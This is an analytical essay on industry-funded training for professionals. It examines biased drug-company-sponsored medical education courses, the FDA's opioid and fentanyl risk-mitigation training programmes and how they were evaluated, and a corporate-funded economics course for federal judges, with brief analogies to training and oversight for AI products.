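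None of the 27 modules mentioned that amphetamines can cause addiction, heart attacks, strokes or sudden death. The modules that discussed side effects listed only reduced appetite, dry mouth, headache and insomnia. Speakers also repeatedly pointed out that patients lost weight on lisdexamfetamine but not on other treatments, although the drug was not approved for weight loss and its label advised against that use.

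The modules did include warnings about the side effects of topiramate, a competing drug that some doctors use for binge eating. A short course might reasonably skip side effects altogether, but the omission is much harder to excuse when the course covers those of a competing drug.

Jung and Fugh-Berman also found 29 slides that appeared in more than one module, including a map of the United States covered with faces, illustrating how common binge eating is, that appeared in 11. They suspected that the company had written a set of slides and given it to the speakers. They may be right, but the repeated slides are weaker evidence than the missing warnings because there are other ways the slides could have spread. Staff of a single treatment centre accounted for 13 of them and could have shared them. An education company that produced several modules could also have reused its own slides.

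### How a biased course can seem fair

Doctors usually take a course on binge eating because they know little about it. They may notice if the speaker exaggerates, but only someone who already knows the drug's label could notice that a stroke warning is missing, and that person has less need of the course. The triage nurses in the hospital example would have the same difficulty with a lesson that never mentioned elderly patients without chest pain.

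Emphasis is almost as hard to judge. In one of Bowman's courses, 60 per cent of the mentions were of a single drug, but a listener would have had to keep a tally to know that. The listener would also have needed to know how much attention the drug deserved, since a large share might be fair if it were the best-studied drug in its class.

Checks for bias can entirely miss a course that promotes a disease. The Cleveland Clinic asked participants to rate whether an activity was free of bias "for or against a specific product". A 2010 course on low sexual desire could get full marks because there was no approved drug for the condition. The company funding the course could still benefit years later if more doctors were looking for the disorder when its drug reached the market.

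The tests at the end of a module can teach the same lesson. Fugh-Berman and Jung (2020), in *Response*, describe a question from the medical website Medscape about a 265-pound woman with a sore back. The answer marked correct was to ask her privately about binge eating, and advising a strict diet and exercise was marked wrong. Fugh-Berman and Jung consider the rejected answer far more rational, which is debatable, because asking a patient about her eating is easy and harmless. But a doctor who learns to ask this of every heavy patient will diagnose many more cases of binge eating disorder, for which Shire sold the only approved drug.

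Bias can also affect which courses exist. Van Harrison, who ran CME at the University of Michigan's medical school, told American Medical News (2004) that organisations more often teach about diseases with profitable drugs because companies will fund those courses. Even if each course were balanced, doctors would still hear too much about some diseases and too little about others. Evaluation forms couldn't reveal this because doctors rate only the courses they attend. Jung and Fugh-Berman wanted to compare Shire's modules on binge eating with independent ones, but they couldn't find any.

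### Could the analysts have found no bias?

Fugh-Berman and Jung claim that their own studies, and every other study of marketing messages or prescribing after company-funded courses, have found commercial bias because "it is almost always there". But a finding of bias is only informative if the study could have found none, and the two studies of online modules would have had trouble finding none.

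The researchers read the modules, noted recurring messages and judged which would help the sponsor. But almost any course about a neglected disease will tell doctors that it is common, often missed and makes patients miserable. A charity with no drug to sell could easily include all three messages in a course on coeliac disease. Graham McMahon, the ACCME's president, made a similar objection to the study of low desire. He reviewed the ten messages and considered them appropriate ways to describe "an established disorder", according to Policy and Medicine's *ACCME* (2015).

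McMahon had some grounds for this, because the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses still listed the disorder when the modules appeared, though it later merged the diagnosis with another. Meixel and colleagues reply that no reliable evidence shows the disorder to be a real medical condition. Their argument about bias depends heavily on this medical dispute, which reading more modules can't settle. Their case would be stronger if they had counted how many of the 14 modules told doctors about other causes of low desire, such as antidepressants or an unhappy relationship.

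Neither study describes hiding the funder from the people reading the modules. These readers learned about the speakers' financial ties from the modules' own disclosures, and they were looking for signs of marketing. An experiment suggests that knowing about such ties can matter. In *Evaluating Conflicts of Interest in Research Presented in CME Venues*, Davis, Galliher and colleagues sent pairs of trained monitors to 19 research talks at two family medicine conferences. Only one monitor in each pair knew the details of the speaker's conflict of interest.

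The two monitors disagreed about nine of the 19 talks on the seemingly factual question of whether the speaker had mentioned a product available from only one company. They also disagreed about nine talks when asked whether the evidence supported the speaker's positions, and in seven of these only the monitor who didn't know about the conflict thought it did. With so few talks, some of this could be chance, and the informed monitors may have been right. Knowing about a conflict can make a reader properly alert or unfairly suspicious, and a study without blinding can't show which has happened.

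Fugh-Berman and Jung also dismiss evidence against their view too easily. Medscape's reviewers had found its binge eating courses free of bias, but Fugh-Berman and Jung answered that this "means nothing", because companies design biased courses to avoid suspicion. That may be true of some courses, but by that reasoning no reviewer's finding could count in a course's favour.

These criticisms mostly do not apply to the missing warnings about lisdexamfetamine, because anyone can check the 27 modules for the serious harms listed on the drug's label, whatever they think of drug companies. But this finding still needs a comparison with independent courses. If those leave out serious harms just as often, the problem is with CME in general rather than with company funding.

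Researchers could run a fairer test at little cost by choosing a subject with many funded and unfunded courses, such as high blood pressure, and removing the names of funders and speakers from the transcripts. Readers would then check each transcript against a list of harms and alternative treatments fixed in advance. The two studies of online modules both began with a disease whose status the authors already doubted, so they are better evidence of how bad funded courses can get than of what the average one is like.

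### What doctors prescribe afterwards

In *Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding* (1988), Bowman and Pearle asked 374 doctors which drugs they prescribed, first just before a course and again six months later. Each doctor attended one of three courses, and a different company provided most of the funding for each course. Daniel Carlat, a psychiatrist and critic of company funding, gives the detailed results in *Using CME to Build Market Share* (Carlat Psychiatry Blog, 2008).

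Two of the courses covered calcium channel blockers. Procardia's share of the doctors' new prescriptions for these drugs rose from 47.9% to 53.5% after the course its maker funded. Cardizem's share rose from 31.4% to 50.1% after the course its own maker funded, while Procardia's fell to 29.3%. The third course covered beta blockers, and its sponsor's drug also gained the most. Bowman and Pearle considered the competing drugs basically similar in benefits, side effects and cost, so the shifts probably did little to help patients.

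The study has serious flaws, as Carlat admits. The doctors reported their own prescribing from memory, and many didn't return the forms. For two of the three courses, the researchers couldn't match a doctor's earlier answers to the later ones, so slightly different groups may have replied each time. They also had no comparison group of similar doctors who had skipped the courses. Cardizem might have been gaining everywhere that year, and sales representatives may have visited the doctors after the course. Still, the sponsor's drug gained all three times, which is striking.

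In 2015, the German psychiatrist Klaus Lieb presented newer evidence at the *Cologne Consensus Conference* that German doctors who attended sponsored courses prescribed more patented drugs and fewer generics than doctors who avoided such courses. Jung and Fugh-Berman cite a study of 160 German doctors with the same result. This kind of comparison can't show that the courses caused the difference, because a doctor who distrusts drug companies will probably avoid both their courses and their expensive new products.

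Medscape measured the effect of one of its own Shire-funded courses by describing a patient with binge-eating disorder and asking doctors, before and after the course, what they would do. The share who said they would continue lisdexamfetamine rose from 40% to 82%. Fugh-Berman and Jung call this "a sizable return on investment". But the doctors gave their second answers just after the course had taught them the expected one, so on Kirkpatrick's levels the result is closer to knowledge than behaviour. Continuing the drug may also have been right for that patient. A better study would use pharmacy records from six months later to count how many patients started the drug, and how many of those had a heart condition that made it dangerous.

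### The case for company funding

In 2008, the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) commissioned Ronald Cervero and Jiang He of the University of Georgia to review the evidence on whether continuing medical education (CME) is biased. They started with about 2,000 articles, kept ten, and concluded that there was "no empirical evidence to support or refute" the idea, as quoted in Carlat Psychiatry Blog's *Literature Review Shows that Commercial CME is Hopelessly Biased* (2008). The ACCME also paid for an update by Cervero and Gaines, *Is There a Relationship between Commercial Support and Bias*.

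Carlat objected that the reviewers had changed the question. One of their ten articles covered 29 studies of contact between doctors and drug companies, and its author concluded that such contact appeared to affect prescribing. Cervero and He replied that none of the 29 studies had measured harm to patients. Harm is much harder to show than bias, and Carlat pointed out that drug advertisements would pass the same test, since nobody has shown that a particular advertisement harmed anyone.

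Carlat is right about this, but he overstates the evidence on the other side. Only two of the 29 studies dealt purely with accredited courses. The rest covered other dealings between companies and doctors, so they don't show what happens when an accredited organisation controls the content. Bowman's two studies provide some evidence, so "no evidence" is too strong, but Carlat's "overwhelming" is also far too strong. The ACCME had written the rules whose success was in question, so it would have done better to let another body choose the reviewers.

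McMahon also cites research showing that CME improves doctors' work. Policy and Medicine mentions a summary of eight reviews, and the five that examined CME's effectiveness concluded that it improves both doctors' performance and patients' health. This is a good reason to have courses, and perhaps to accept company money if there would otherwise be fewer of them. But it also means that a slanted course can change what doctors do.

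The most practical argument for company funding is that it lowers what doctors pay. Doctors spent a little over $1,400 each on CME in 2007 and would have paid about $3,500 without company funding, according to I.M. Matters (2011), a magazine for specialists in internal medicine. In the survey by Tabas and colleagues, 42% of respondents were willing to pay higher fees to reduce or remove company funding, and only 15% wanted to abolish it. Most also underestimated what a course costs to run. A group that supports ties with industry told Krupa that the funding brings courses to more places and gets information about new treatments to doctors faster.

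This argument has become weaker since then. Registration fees brought in $2.08 billion in 2025, up from $1.31 billion ten years earlier. To replace every company grant, organisations would have to raise these fees by about 40%, or 80% if they gave up advertising and exhibits too. A 40% increase is much more plausible than the jump from $1,400 to $3,500, but it is still large, and the burden would fall unevenly because many of the funded courses are free online modules. A doctor in a small rural practice might lose more than a specialist whose hospital pays for conferences.

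### Rules that keep companies away from the content

The ACCME has had standards on company funding since 1992 and tightened them in 2004. An accredited organisation must make its own decisions about a course. Everyone who can influence the content must disclose relevant financial ties to the organisation, which must resolve any conflict of interest before the course takes place. The ACCME checks compliance when it renews an organisation's accreditation, and can put an offender on probation or remove its accreditation.

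The ban on accrediting companies themselves applies to any business that makes or sells health care goods or services "consumed by, or used on, patients", according to *Commercial Interests in Continuing Medical Education* (2020). The article raises the question of whether this covers sellers of electronic health records, since doctors use the software but don't give it to patients. The same question could arise for the maker of an AI triage assistant. A rule written for pills and implants might let that company offer doctors credit for courses about its own product.

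The ACCME once considered a proposal to end company funding of CME and asked for comments on it. Public Citizen's *Comments Advocating a Ban on Commercial Support for Continuing Medical Education* strongly supported the proposal, but the funding has continued.

The standards have probably stopped some of the crudest practices. Bowman and Pearle thought that sales representatives might have influenced doctors at the courses they studied, and Carlat, a critic of the ACCME, acknowledges that representatives are no longer allowed to do this at CME events. The disclosure requirement also let Jung and Fugh-Berman find out who had funded the binge eating modules and which speakers had received money from Shire.

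But those modules came from accredited organisations, about a decade after the ACCME tightened its rules. Either the organisations followed the rules and their formal independence didn't prevent 27 courses from leaving out the drug's worst dangers, or they broke the rules and the checks didn't stop them. Seven of the 16 speakers had received consulting fees from Shire, and those seven appeared more often than the others.

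The ACCME's own figures don't show whether the standards work. It made 150 accreditation decisions about national organisations in 2025, and 1% ended in probation or loss of accreditation. This low rate could mean that nearly all the organisations follow the standards or that the inspections are lenient. Speakers' ties to industry remained the most common reason for probation and for demanding a progress report. Low rates of perceived bias are also weak evidence that the standards work, because doctors may not recognise the bias when they fill in the forms.

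Few organisations check how their courses affect patients. In 2025, they measured patients' health in some way for 12% of courses, and used an objective measure, such as a test or observation, for fewer than a fifth of those, or about 2% of all courses. They often relied instead on doctors' own reports of what they had learned or changed.

The ACCME could improve these courses without banning grants. It could require any course that recommends a drug to list the serious harms given on the drug's label, and have pharmacists check a random sample of courses each year without being told who funded them. These measures would probably have caught the binge eating modules. Companies could also pay into a common fund and let doctors' organisations decide which diseases to cover. Some companies would give less if they couldn't choose the subject, and the size of the drop would roughly measure how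 much of their funding had been marketing.

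## Opioid safety courses paid for by opioid makers

From 2012 the FDA required the makers of long-acting opioids, which are strong painkillers related to morphine, to pay for courses on prescribing them safely. Accredited organisations built the courses on an FDA outline that listed the dangers to cover, which the organisers of the binge eating courses had not been given. A government that wanted AI developers to fund safety training for their customers could easily copy this design.

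Opioid makers had paid for teaching about pain long before that. Grundy, Mazzarello and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of educational events for physicians and nurses in Australia*, write that Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in 1996 and sponsored more than 20,000 educational programmes about pain. Such campaigns greatly played down the risk of addiction. Makers also helped fund a pain course at a research university that gave students free textbooks playing down the same risk.

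Purdue's owners sold opioids abroad through a network of companies called Mundipharma. Grundy and colleagues counted 3,411 events about pain that opioid makers sponsored in Australia between 2011 and 2015, and Mundipharma paid for 3,262 of them. The count may be somewhat high because the researchers assumed a Mundipharma event was about pain unless its description suggested otherwise. The most common topic was chronic pain, although there was little evidence that opioids help with it long term, except in cancer patients.

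In 2012 the FDA made opioid makers pay for courses meant to correct the overprescribing that the industry's earlier teaching had encouraged.

### How the programme divided the work

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for a drug whose dangers a label can't control well enough. The FDA sets the requirements, and the manufacturer runs the programme and reports on it. The REMS for long-acting opioids, which relieve pain for many hours at a time, covered eight companies at first and 33 by 2017.

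The companies jointly gave grants to accredited organisations, which wrote the courses. The topics in the FDA's outline included the drugs' risks, which patients shouldn't take them, dangerous combinations with other drugs, changing the dose and stopping treatment (Secrest, Phillips and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of the extended-release/long-acting opioid analgesics risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*). Doctors could choose whether to take a course.

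The FDA therefore had the most say over what the courses covered, and the organisations running them chose the length and format. The companies had to check whether the training worked, the part of a course that a seller has the least reason to do well.

### Who took the courses and what they knew

The FDA wanted 60% of the 320,000 doctors and other professionals who prescribed long-acting opioids to take a course by 2016. Only 88,316 (27.6%) did. Heyward, Olson and colleagues found these figures in 9,739 pages of FDA documents for their 2019 review of the programme in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They requested the documents in 2012, and the FDA began to release them in 2018.

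A year after the FDA approved the programme, when the courses had only recently begun, 1,147 prescribers had enrolled. After three years the number was 37,512, less than half the target for that point. The companies told the FDA that many people skipped the final test, that doctors were confused about which courses counted, and that other opioid courses were competing for their time. After the second year the companies promised a publicity campaign, but it hadn't started by the five-year report. Purdue's 20,000 programmes suggest that the industry knew how to reach doctors when it was promoting its drugs.

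The companies also surveyed prescribers about the drugs' risks. Those who had taken a course answered about 85% of the questions correctly, and the others about 80%. The gap was widest on facts about particular products, where the two groups scored 65% and 54% in the later survey.

Even this small difference is uncertain. For the later survey, the companies invited more than 20,000 prescribers and got 631 complete replies, about 3%. A third of the supposedly untrained group said they had taken a course, which would make the courses look less useful than they were. But nobody had tested the trained group before the course, and doctors who volunteer for a safety course may already know more than their colleagues. The FDA eventually told the companies to stop doing the survey because the two groups weren't comparable.

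The companies did report that fatal overdoses of long-acting opioids had fallen in Florida, Oregon and Washington and among two large groups of insured patients. But prescribing of these drugs had started to fall before the courses began, and states and insurers were also trying to reduce it. In one of the companies' own analyses, prescriptions for long-acting opioids fell by 6.9%, while prescriptions for short-acting ones, which the programme didn't cover, fell by 15.6%. If the courses had been the main cause, prescriptions should have fallen more for the drugs they covered.

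The companies could have compared the patients of trained and untrained doctors. The FDA suggested such studies after the third-year report, but the companies had done none by the fifth-year report. In 2017 the FDA concluded that it was "unable to determine" whether the programme was reducing addiction, overdoses and deaths.

One of Heyward's co-authors was an unpaid witness for the city of Baltimore in its lawsuit against opioid makers, and another had co-founded a consultancy whose clients included people suing those companies. These interests are less of a concern because the main figures come from the companies' own reports.

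### How a course can follow the outline and still favour opioids

The FDA had at least 10% of the courses audited each year. Between 69% and 90% of the audited courses met every requirement, depending on the year. The others failed because they hadn't disclosed their funding or hadn't dealt with conflicts of interest, and Heyward and colleagues report no failures over content. The companies said the disclosure lapses hadn't materially changed what the courses taught.

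Goodwin, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Increase your Confidence in Opioid Prescribing*, came to a very different view of the content. In 2018 they watched all the online courses that the companies had funded under the programme, each of them several times, and noted the messages that kept recurring. They judged every one of these messages to be at least somewhat at odds with federal guidelines. Among them were:

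- Chronic pain is common and doctors don't treat it enough.
- Long-acting opioids suit chronic pain better than short-acting ones.
- There is no group of patients for whom opioids are completely inappropriate.
- Screening and monitoring tools prevent problems with opioids.
- Street drugs cause addiction, overdose and death, and prescription opioids do not.

Some of these are plainly wrong. In 2018 prescription opioids were involved in about a quarter of opioid overdose deaths in the United States. The message about long-acting opioids contradicted 2016 guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, which advised doctors starting a patient on opioids for chronic pain to use short-acting ones. Others are harder to judge, since chronic pain really is common.

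The audits and Goodwin's study may both be right, because an auditor with an outline checks whether a course includes the required material. Suppose the outline says that doctors must learn to assess a patient's risk of addiction. A course could spend twenty minutes on untreated pain and five on a screening questionnaire, then add that a doctor who uses the questionnaire can prescribe with confidence. The auditor would mark risk assessment as covered, and the checklist would have no place to record the reassurance or the time spent on untreated pain.

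The outline may also have encouraged this. According to Secrest and colleagues, it aimed to teach doctors five things: how to assess patients for treatment with long-acting opioids; how to start, adjust and stop the drugs; how to manage continuing treatment; how to advise patients; and what the individual products do. Only the first deals directly with whether a patient should have the drug at all. The FDA wrote these aims, so the companies aren't to blame for them, but a course that mostly assumes the drug will be used would have suited the companies selling it.

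Records from the opioid maker Mallinckrodt give some idea of what it hoped to gain from funding courses. *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions* (Bernisson and Sismondo, 2024) examines 876 Mallinckrodt contracts that became public through lawsuits. The company gave $2.5 million to an education company for courses on risk management, in response to the FDA's programme. The manager in charge listed informal goals, including better results for patients "through education on higher doses" and a better reputation with the FDA and influential doctors. It seems unlikely that a company selling the drugs wanted to warn doctors about higher doses, though the phrase could mean that. The list doesn't show what the lecturers said.

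Goodwin's study shares two weaknesses with co-author Adriane Fugh-Berman's work on low sexual desire and binge eating. The researchers knew who had funded the courses, and they had no independent courses for comparison. Many pain specialists sincerely believed that doctors were leaving patients in pain, and might have taught the same thing without a grant. The study also left out live courses and didn't examine the speakers' ties to industry.

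At least one later course doesn't fit the pattern well. The slides of SCOPE of Pain (2025), a Boston University course that opioid makers fund, mention "financial misalignment favoring use of medications", which is unlikely to help sell opioids. They also say that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to get opioids for pain. A critic might see this as another way of saying that doctors don't treat pain enough, but it is a research finding, and a fair course on pain ought to include it.

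A better audit would have someone who doesn't know who funded the course watch all of it and record how long it spends on treatments other than opioids, whether it describes a case in which the doctor should refuse to prescribe them, and whether it says that people who take opioids exactly as prescribed can become addicted. The outline leaves out these questions, but answering them would take no longer than checking the outline.

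### The same doctors before and after a course

Secrest and colleagues eventually did part of what the FDA had asked for. They studied 24,428 prescribers who had completed one organisation's courses between 2013 and 2016, using pharmacy records to compare what each prescribed in the year before the course and the year after.

Two of their measures concern opioid tolerance. The body gets used to opioids taken every day, so a dose that is safe for a daily user may stop the breathing of someone who isn't tolerant. Some long-acting opioids are therefore only for tolerant patients. The researchers also looked at patients taking other drugs that slow the brain and can make an opioid deadlier.

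| Patients of the trained prescribers | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Not tolerant, among those given drugs meant only for tolerant patients | 65.9% | 65.2% |
| Not tolerant, among those on high doses | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Also taking a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative), among all those on long-acting opioids | 18.2% | 17.3% |
| Also taking a muscle relaxant, among all those on long-acting opioids | 20.5% | 20.6% |

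Secrest and colleagues concluded that the training had not led to any change large enough to matter to patients. When they adjusted for how much each doctor prescribed, the first figure in the table fell by 2.8 percentage points instead of 0.7, but about two-thirds of these patients still received a drug that was not meant for them. The pharmacy records may have missed some earlier opioids, such as those given in hospital, so the true share could be lower. But that error would affect both years, so it can't easily explain why so little changed.

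The opioid makers paid for this study, and three of its six authors worked for companies that sell long-acting opioids. The companies had good reason to want the courses to look useful, which makes the disappointing result easier to believe. But the result did them little commercial harm, because a course that leaves prescribing unchanged doesn't reduce their sales.

A serious gap in the study is that it included only patients who received a long-acting opioid, so it would have missed a doctor who learned on the course to choose another treatment. The number of patients given the restricted drugs fell from 15,451 to 13,725. The courses may have caused some of that drop, but opioid prescribing was falling across the country, and without a group of untrained doctors the researchers couldn't separate the courses' effect from the national trend. They also studied only one organisation's courses.

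The courses may have failed because they addressed the wrong problem. Untrained prescribers already scored about 80% on the companies' survey, so ignorance of the main risks can't have been the only reason for bad prescribing. The live sessions averaged three and a half to four hours, often as part of a full day of talks, and Secrest and colleagues note that short courses with little interaction tend to be less effective. They also suspect that the doctors who sign up for an optional safety course need it least.

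### Compulsory certification for fentanyl

The FDA ran a much stricter programme for fentanyl products that are absorbed quickly through the lining of the mouth or nose, mostly lozenges, tablets and sprays. Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine. The FDA had approved these products only for cancer patients who already took opioids around the clock and still had sudden bursts of pain. From March 2012, doctors and pharmacists could prescribe or dispense them to outpatients only if they had taken the training and enrolled, and they had to repeat both every two years. Patients had to sign a form saying they understood the risks.

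For *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, Rollman, Heyward and colleagues also obtained the FDA's files on this programme. The manufacturers measured knowledge by surveying a sample of enrolled prescribers, most of whom knew the central rule that patients who aren't opioid-tolerant must not have the drug. Insurance records showed that a large share of the patients who received it weren't opioid-tolerant.

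| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Prescribers who knew that the drug could kill a patient who isn't tolerant, at any dose (fifth-year survey) | 91.8% |
| Prescribers who knew that such patients must not have it (fifth-year survey) | 88.4% |
| Patients who weren't tolerant (fourth-year insurance records) | 51% |
| Patients who weren't tolerant (fifth-year insurance records) | 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product |

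The HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the FDA's parent department, gives a lower figure for the fourth year. Its report *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) found that 42% of patients weren't opioid-tolerant when they first got the drug. That is still a high rate for a mistake that nine in ten prescribers could identify on a questionnaire.

Part of the gap could come from the data. Only 5.8% of the prescribers the manufacturers contacted over the five years completed a survey, for which they received $125, and careful doctors may have been more likely to reply. A small number of heavy prescribers could also account for many of the badly chosen patients but hardly affect the survey results. The survey questions were also mostly easy. On a harder one, 23% of prescribers wrongly said that a patient could stay on the fentanyl after stopping regular opioids. These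 doctors may have known the rule but failed to see that it applied to a patient whose treatment had changed.

Other doctors seem to have known the rules and disagreed with them. In the fourth-year survey, 34% of prescribers said they gave the drug to patients with chronic pain that wasn't from cancer. Doctors may legally prescribe a drug for a use that the FDA hasn't approved, but these doctors had been trained not to prescribe this one for such pain. Most said they did so because it worked well, it worked fast or other drugs had failed. In a survey a year later, only 18% of prescribers believed that the FDA had approved this use. The two surveys questioned different people, but together they suggest that many of the doctors who broke this rule knew it, and that another lesson on the approved uses would have done little to change what they prescribed.

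### Swapping facts about patients for facts about doctors

The fentanyl programme also became less demanding. At first a doctor had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". The manufacturers and some doctors complained that this restricted doctors' judgement. The FDA replaced it with a statement that began "I understand that patients considered opioid tolerant are those who", followed by a list of doses. A doctor could honestly sign the new version even if the patient wasn't tolerant.

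The survey question also changed. For the first four years, it was whether doctors prescribed the drug for chronic non-cancer pain, and in the fourth year 65% correctly answered no. In the fifth year, the question was whether the FDA had approved the drug for this use, and 78% answered correctly. On Kirkpatrick's levels, the question had moved from behaviour back to knowledge, so the higher score doesn't show that prescribing improved.

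The manufacturers and the FDA had also agreed on a low standard for these surveys, in which a point counted as well enough understood if 65% of people answered correctly. The threshold was 80% for long-acting opioids, which are less dangerous in a single dose.

The manufacturers were supposed to identify doctors who prescribed the drug to patients who weren't opioid-tolerant, and to warn, suspend or remove them. In five years they reported no such prescriptions and removed nobody for inappropriate prescribing, although insurance records in a single report suggested there were 12,916 such patients. A company that removes a doctor from the programme loses all future sales from that doctor's prescriptions. The FDA would have done better to give this job to an insurer or a state agency, which has the records and earns nothing from the sales.

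Some evidence suggests that the programme helped. In *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (2019), Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, whose team included an FDA employee, studied patients with Medicare drug coverage from 2010 to 2014. Before the programme, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients with no known tolerance. This share fell by more than a fifth when the programme started, then kept falling by about 2% a month. The team defined tolerance more loosely than the manufacturers did, which may explain why their starting figure is lower than Rollman's later ones.

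This is better evidence than a survey because it shows what happened to patients and accounts for the trend before the programme. But the training, the enrolment and the patients' forms were all introduced together, so the study can't show which of them caused the change. The number of doctors prescribing the drug fell steeply, and some may have decided the paperwork wasn't worth it. The total amount prescribed fell by 27% and then climbed back, though fewer doctors were writing the prescriptions.

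In March 2019 the FDA changed its approach, announcing that doctors would have to document a patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription and that everyone who took the drug would be tracked in a register. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, said there might be "a disconnect between prescriber knowledge and prescriber behavior". The new rule addresses that disconnect because a pharmacist can refuse a prescription that comes without the document, regardless of what the doctor remembers from the course.

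### Counting trained doctors instead of harm

The original goal of the FDA's programme for long-acting opioids was to reduce addiction, overdoses and deaths. In 2018 the FDA extended the programme to short-acting opioids and changed the goal to educating prescribers. It would now judge the programme by how many people completed the voluntary training. This moved the measure from the top level of Kirkpatrick's scale, which is results, to below the bottom level, which is whether participants liked the course.

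The FDA had a reasonable case for the change. Many things affect overdose deaths, including illegal fentanyl, state laws and insurers' rules, and the effect of a short course that reached a quarter of prescribers could never have been detected in national figures. Dropping a goal that nobody could measure was also more honest than taking credit for every fall in deaths.

But the FDA could have kept a goal between the two. Secrest's team showed, with data that already existed by the end of 2017, that researchers can use pharmacy records to check whether trained doctors prescribe more safely. If the FDA had made such a comparison a condition of the programme in 2012, it could have learned within a few years that one large set of courses was changing very little, and asked for different ones.

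The Inspector General's report attributes some of the delay to the FDA. The agency often reviewed yearly reports too late for the companies to respond before the next one was due. It also kept asking for better data while the programmes carried on much as before, and it had limited power to punish a company that didn't comply. Meanwhile, some opioid makers were using deceptive marketing that undermined the warnings in the courses, and a doctor who spent one afternoon learning about the risks might then see a sales representative every month.

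The report recommended that the FDA make the training compulsory, and the FDA disagreed. Compulsory training could make it harder for patients in severe pain to find treatment if doctors stop prescribing a drug to avoid the course, as some may have done with fentanyl. The FDA reopened the question at a public meeting in October 2021. Duke-Margolis, a health policy institute at Duke University, set out the agenda in *Margolis-FDA Convening* (2021). The institute's slides from the following spring (Duke-Margolis, 2022) describe a core course for every prescriber in the country, with content that is "consistent, science-based, and unbiased".

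### Training for every registered prescriber

Congress made training compulsory in December 2022 through the Medication Access and Training Expansion (MATE) Act. Doctors and other professionals must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to prescribe opioids and other controlled drugs. Since June 2023, everyone who registers or renews, except veterinarians, must have had eight hours of training on treating patients with opioid or other substance use disorders. The training is required only once. In April 2024, the HHS Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation on compulsory training, recording that the FDA had found an "acceptable alternative", which was probably the new law.

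The Act names professional bodies that may provide the training, such as the American Medical Association and the American Society of Addiction Medicine. It also allows training from other organisations accredited by the ACCME or its equivalents in other professions. Recent graduates can count what they learned at medical school. Commercial course companies can qualify too. Elite Learning's *Mississippi Physician Ebook Continuing Education*, for example, offers doctors a 15-hour course on the risks of prescription opioids that meets both the federal requirement and a Mississippi state requirement.

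An opioid maker can't provide the training itself, because the ACCME doesn't accredit drug companies. But the Act doesn't specify who may pay for it, so an accredited organisation could use a grant from opioid makers. The FDA's older programme still runs on such grants. The syllabus of SCOPE of Pain (2026) shows that opioid makers were still funding the course in July 2026 and that its organisers planned it with the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license doctors.

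The new law solves the most visible problem, attendance. It may also reach doctors who would never have volunteered and have more to learn. But it doesn't require an exam, and doctors confirm that they have done the training by ticking a box on the DEA's form. The fentanyl programme also had compulsory training, and many patients still got a drug that could have killed them.

The law did create a good opportunity to test whether such training works. DEA registrations last three years, so some doctors had a deadline in the summer of 2023 and others as late as 2026, depending on when they had last renewed. That date has little to do with how carefully a doctor prescribes, so researchers could use pharmacy records to compare doctors whose deadline came early with those who still had two years to wait. Unlike Secrest's team, they would have a proper comparison group, and they could also count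 the patients who were never given an opioid.

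## Judges, auditors and officials taught by interested parties

Opioid makers taught people who prescribed their products, and companies have also paid to teach people who rule on their conduct. Between 1976 and 1998, large American corporations helped to fund an economics course for federal judges, and about 40% of federal judges had taken it by 1990. A judge's work is closer than a surgeon's to that of an AI auditor or regulator, because judges decide whether someone else has followed the rules. Courts also publish their decisions, so researchers could check how judges ruled after the course instead of asking whether they had liked it.

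### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

Henry Manne, a law professor, ran the course through his Law and Economics Center, a university research centre. Law and economics is a school of thought that assesses legal rules by their costs and benefits. Under its account of negligence, for example, a precaution is worth requiring only if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. If a $1,000 fence would prevent a 1% chance of a $50,000 accident, the expected loss is $500, so the owner needn't build it.

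*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) describes the course and measures its effects. The course lasted three weeks at first and never less than two, and classes could run from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. Judges studied supply and demand, property rights, monopoly, regulation and some statistics. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, who favoured free markets, and Paul Samuelson, who was more liberal. The center paid all the judges' expenses at a beachside hotel and invited their families.

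Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. In 1980 the Washington Post reported 105 corporate contributors and noted that they were "almost always before a federal judge somewhere". The donors included Exxon, Ford, General Electric and Pfizer. Manne later recalled that he asked eleven big companies for $10,000 each, in letters that stressed antitrust (the law against monopolies and price-fixing), and that all eleven paid.

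Any federal judge could apply, and Manne filled the places in the order applications arrived, so the donors didn't choose which judges attended. He did this partly to avoid the accusation that he was recruiting judges for particular contributors. Judges appointed by presidents of both parties came, and many praised the course. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal member of the Supreme Court, thanked Manne for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses".

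### Comparing judges who went in different years

Judges who sign up for an economics course may already be growing more sceptical of regulation, so comparing them with judges who never attended would mislead. Ash and colleagues found that the two groups were following different trends even before the course. Their main analysis compares judges who attended in different years and excludes those who never attended.

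Suppose Judge A took the course in 1980 and Judge B, from the same court, took it in 1984. The researchers would check whether A's rulings changed more after 1980 than B's did over the same years. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so the two judges should have had similar ones. Until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, and judges who applied a little late had to wait for a later session, so who went first was partly luck. Because B eventually took the course too, this method is much better at measuring effects over a few years than over a career.

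The researchers used about 200,000 cases from the circuit courts, which hear appeals, and about a million criminal sentences from the district courts, which hold trials. The Supreme Court reviews fewer than one in a hundred circuit decisions, so these decisions are nearly always final.

| What changed after the course | Size of the change | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of economic language in circuit opinions | Up by about a third of a standard deviation | Unlikely at first, but the effect fades in the long run |
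| Circuit votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 percentage points | Unlikely |
| Conservative circuit votes in economic cases, first six years | Up 30 points | Unlikely, but the sample is small |
| The same, over all years | Up 5 points | Quite possibly |
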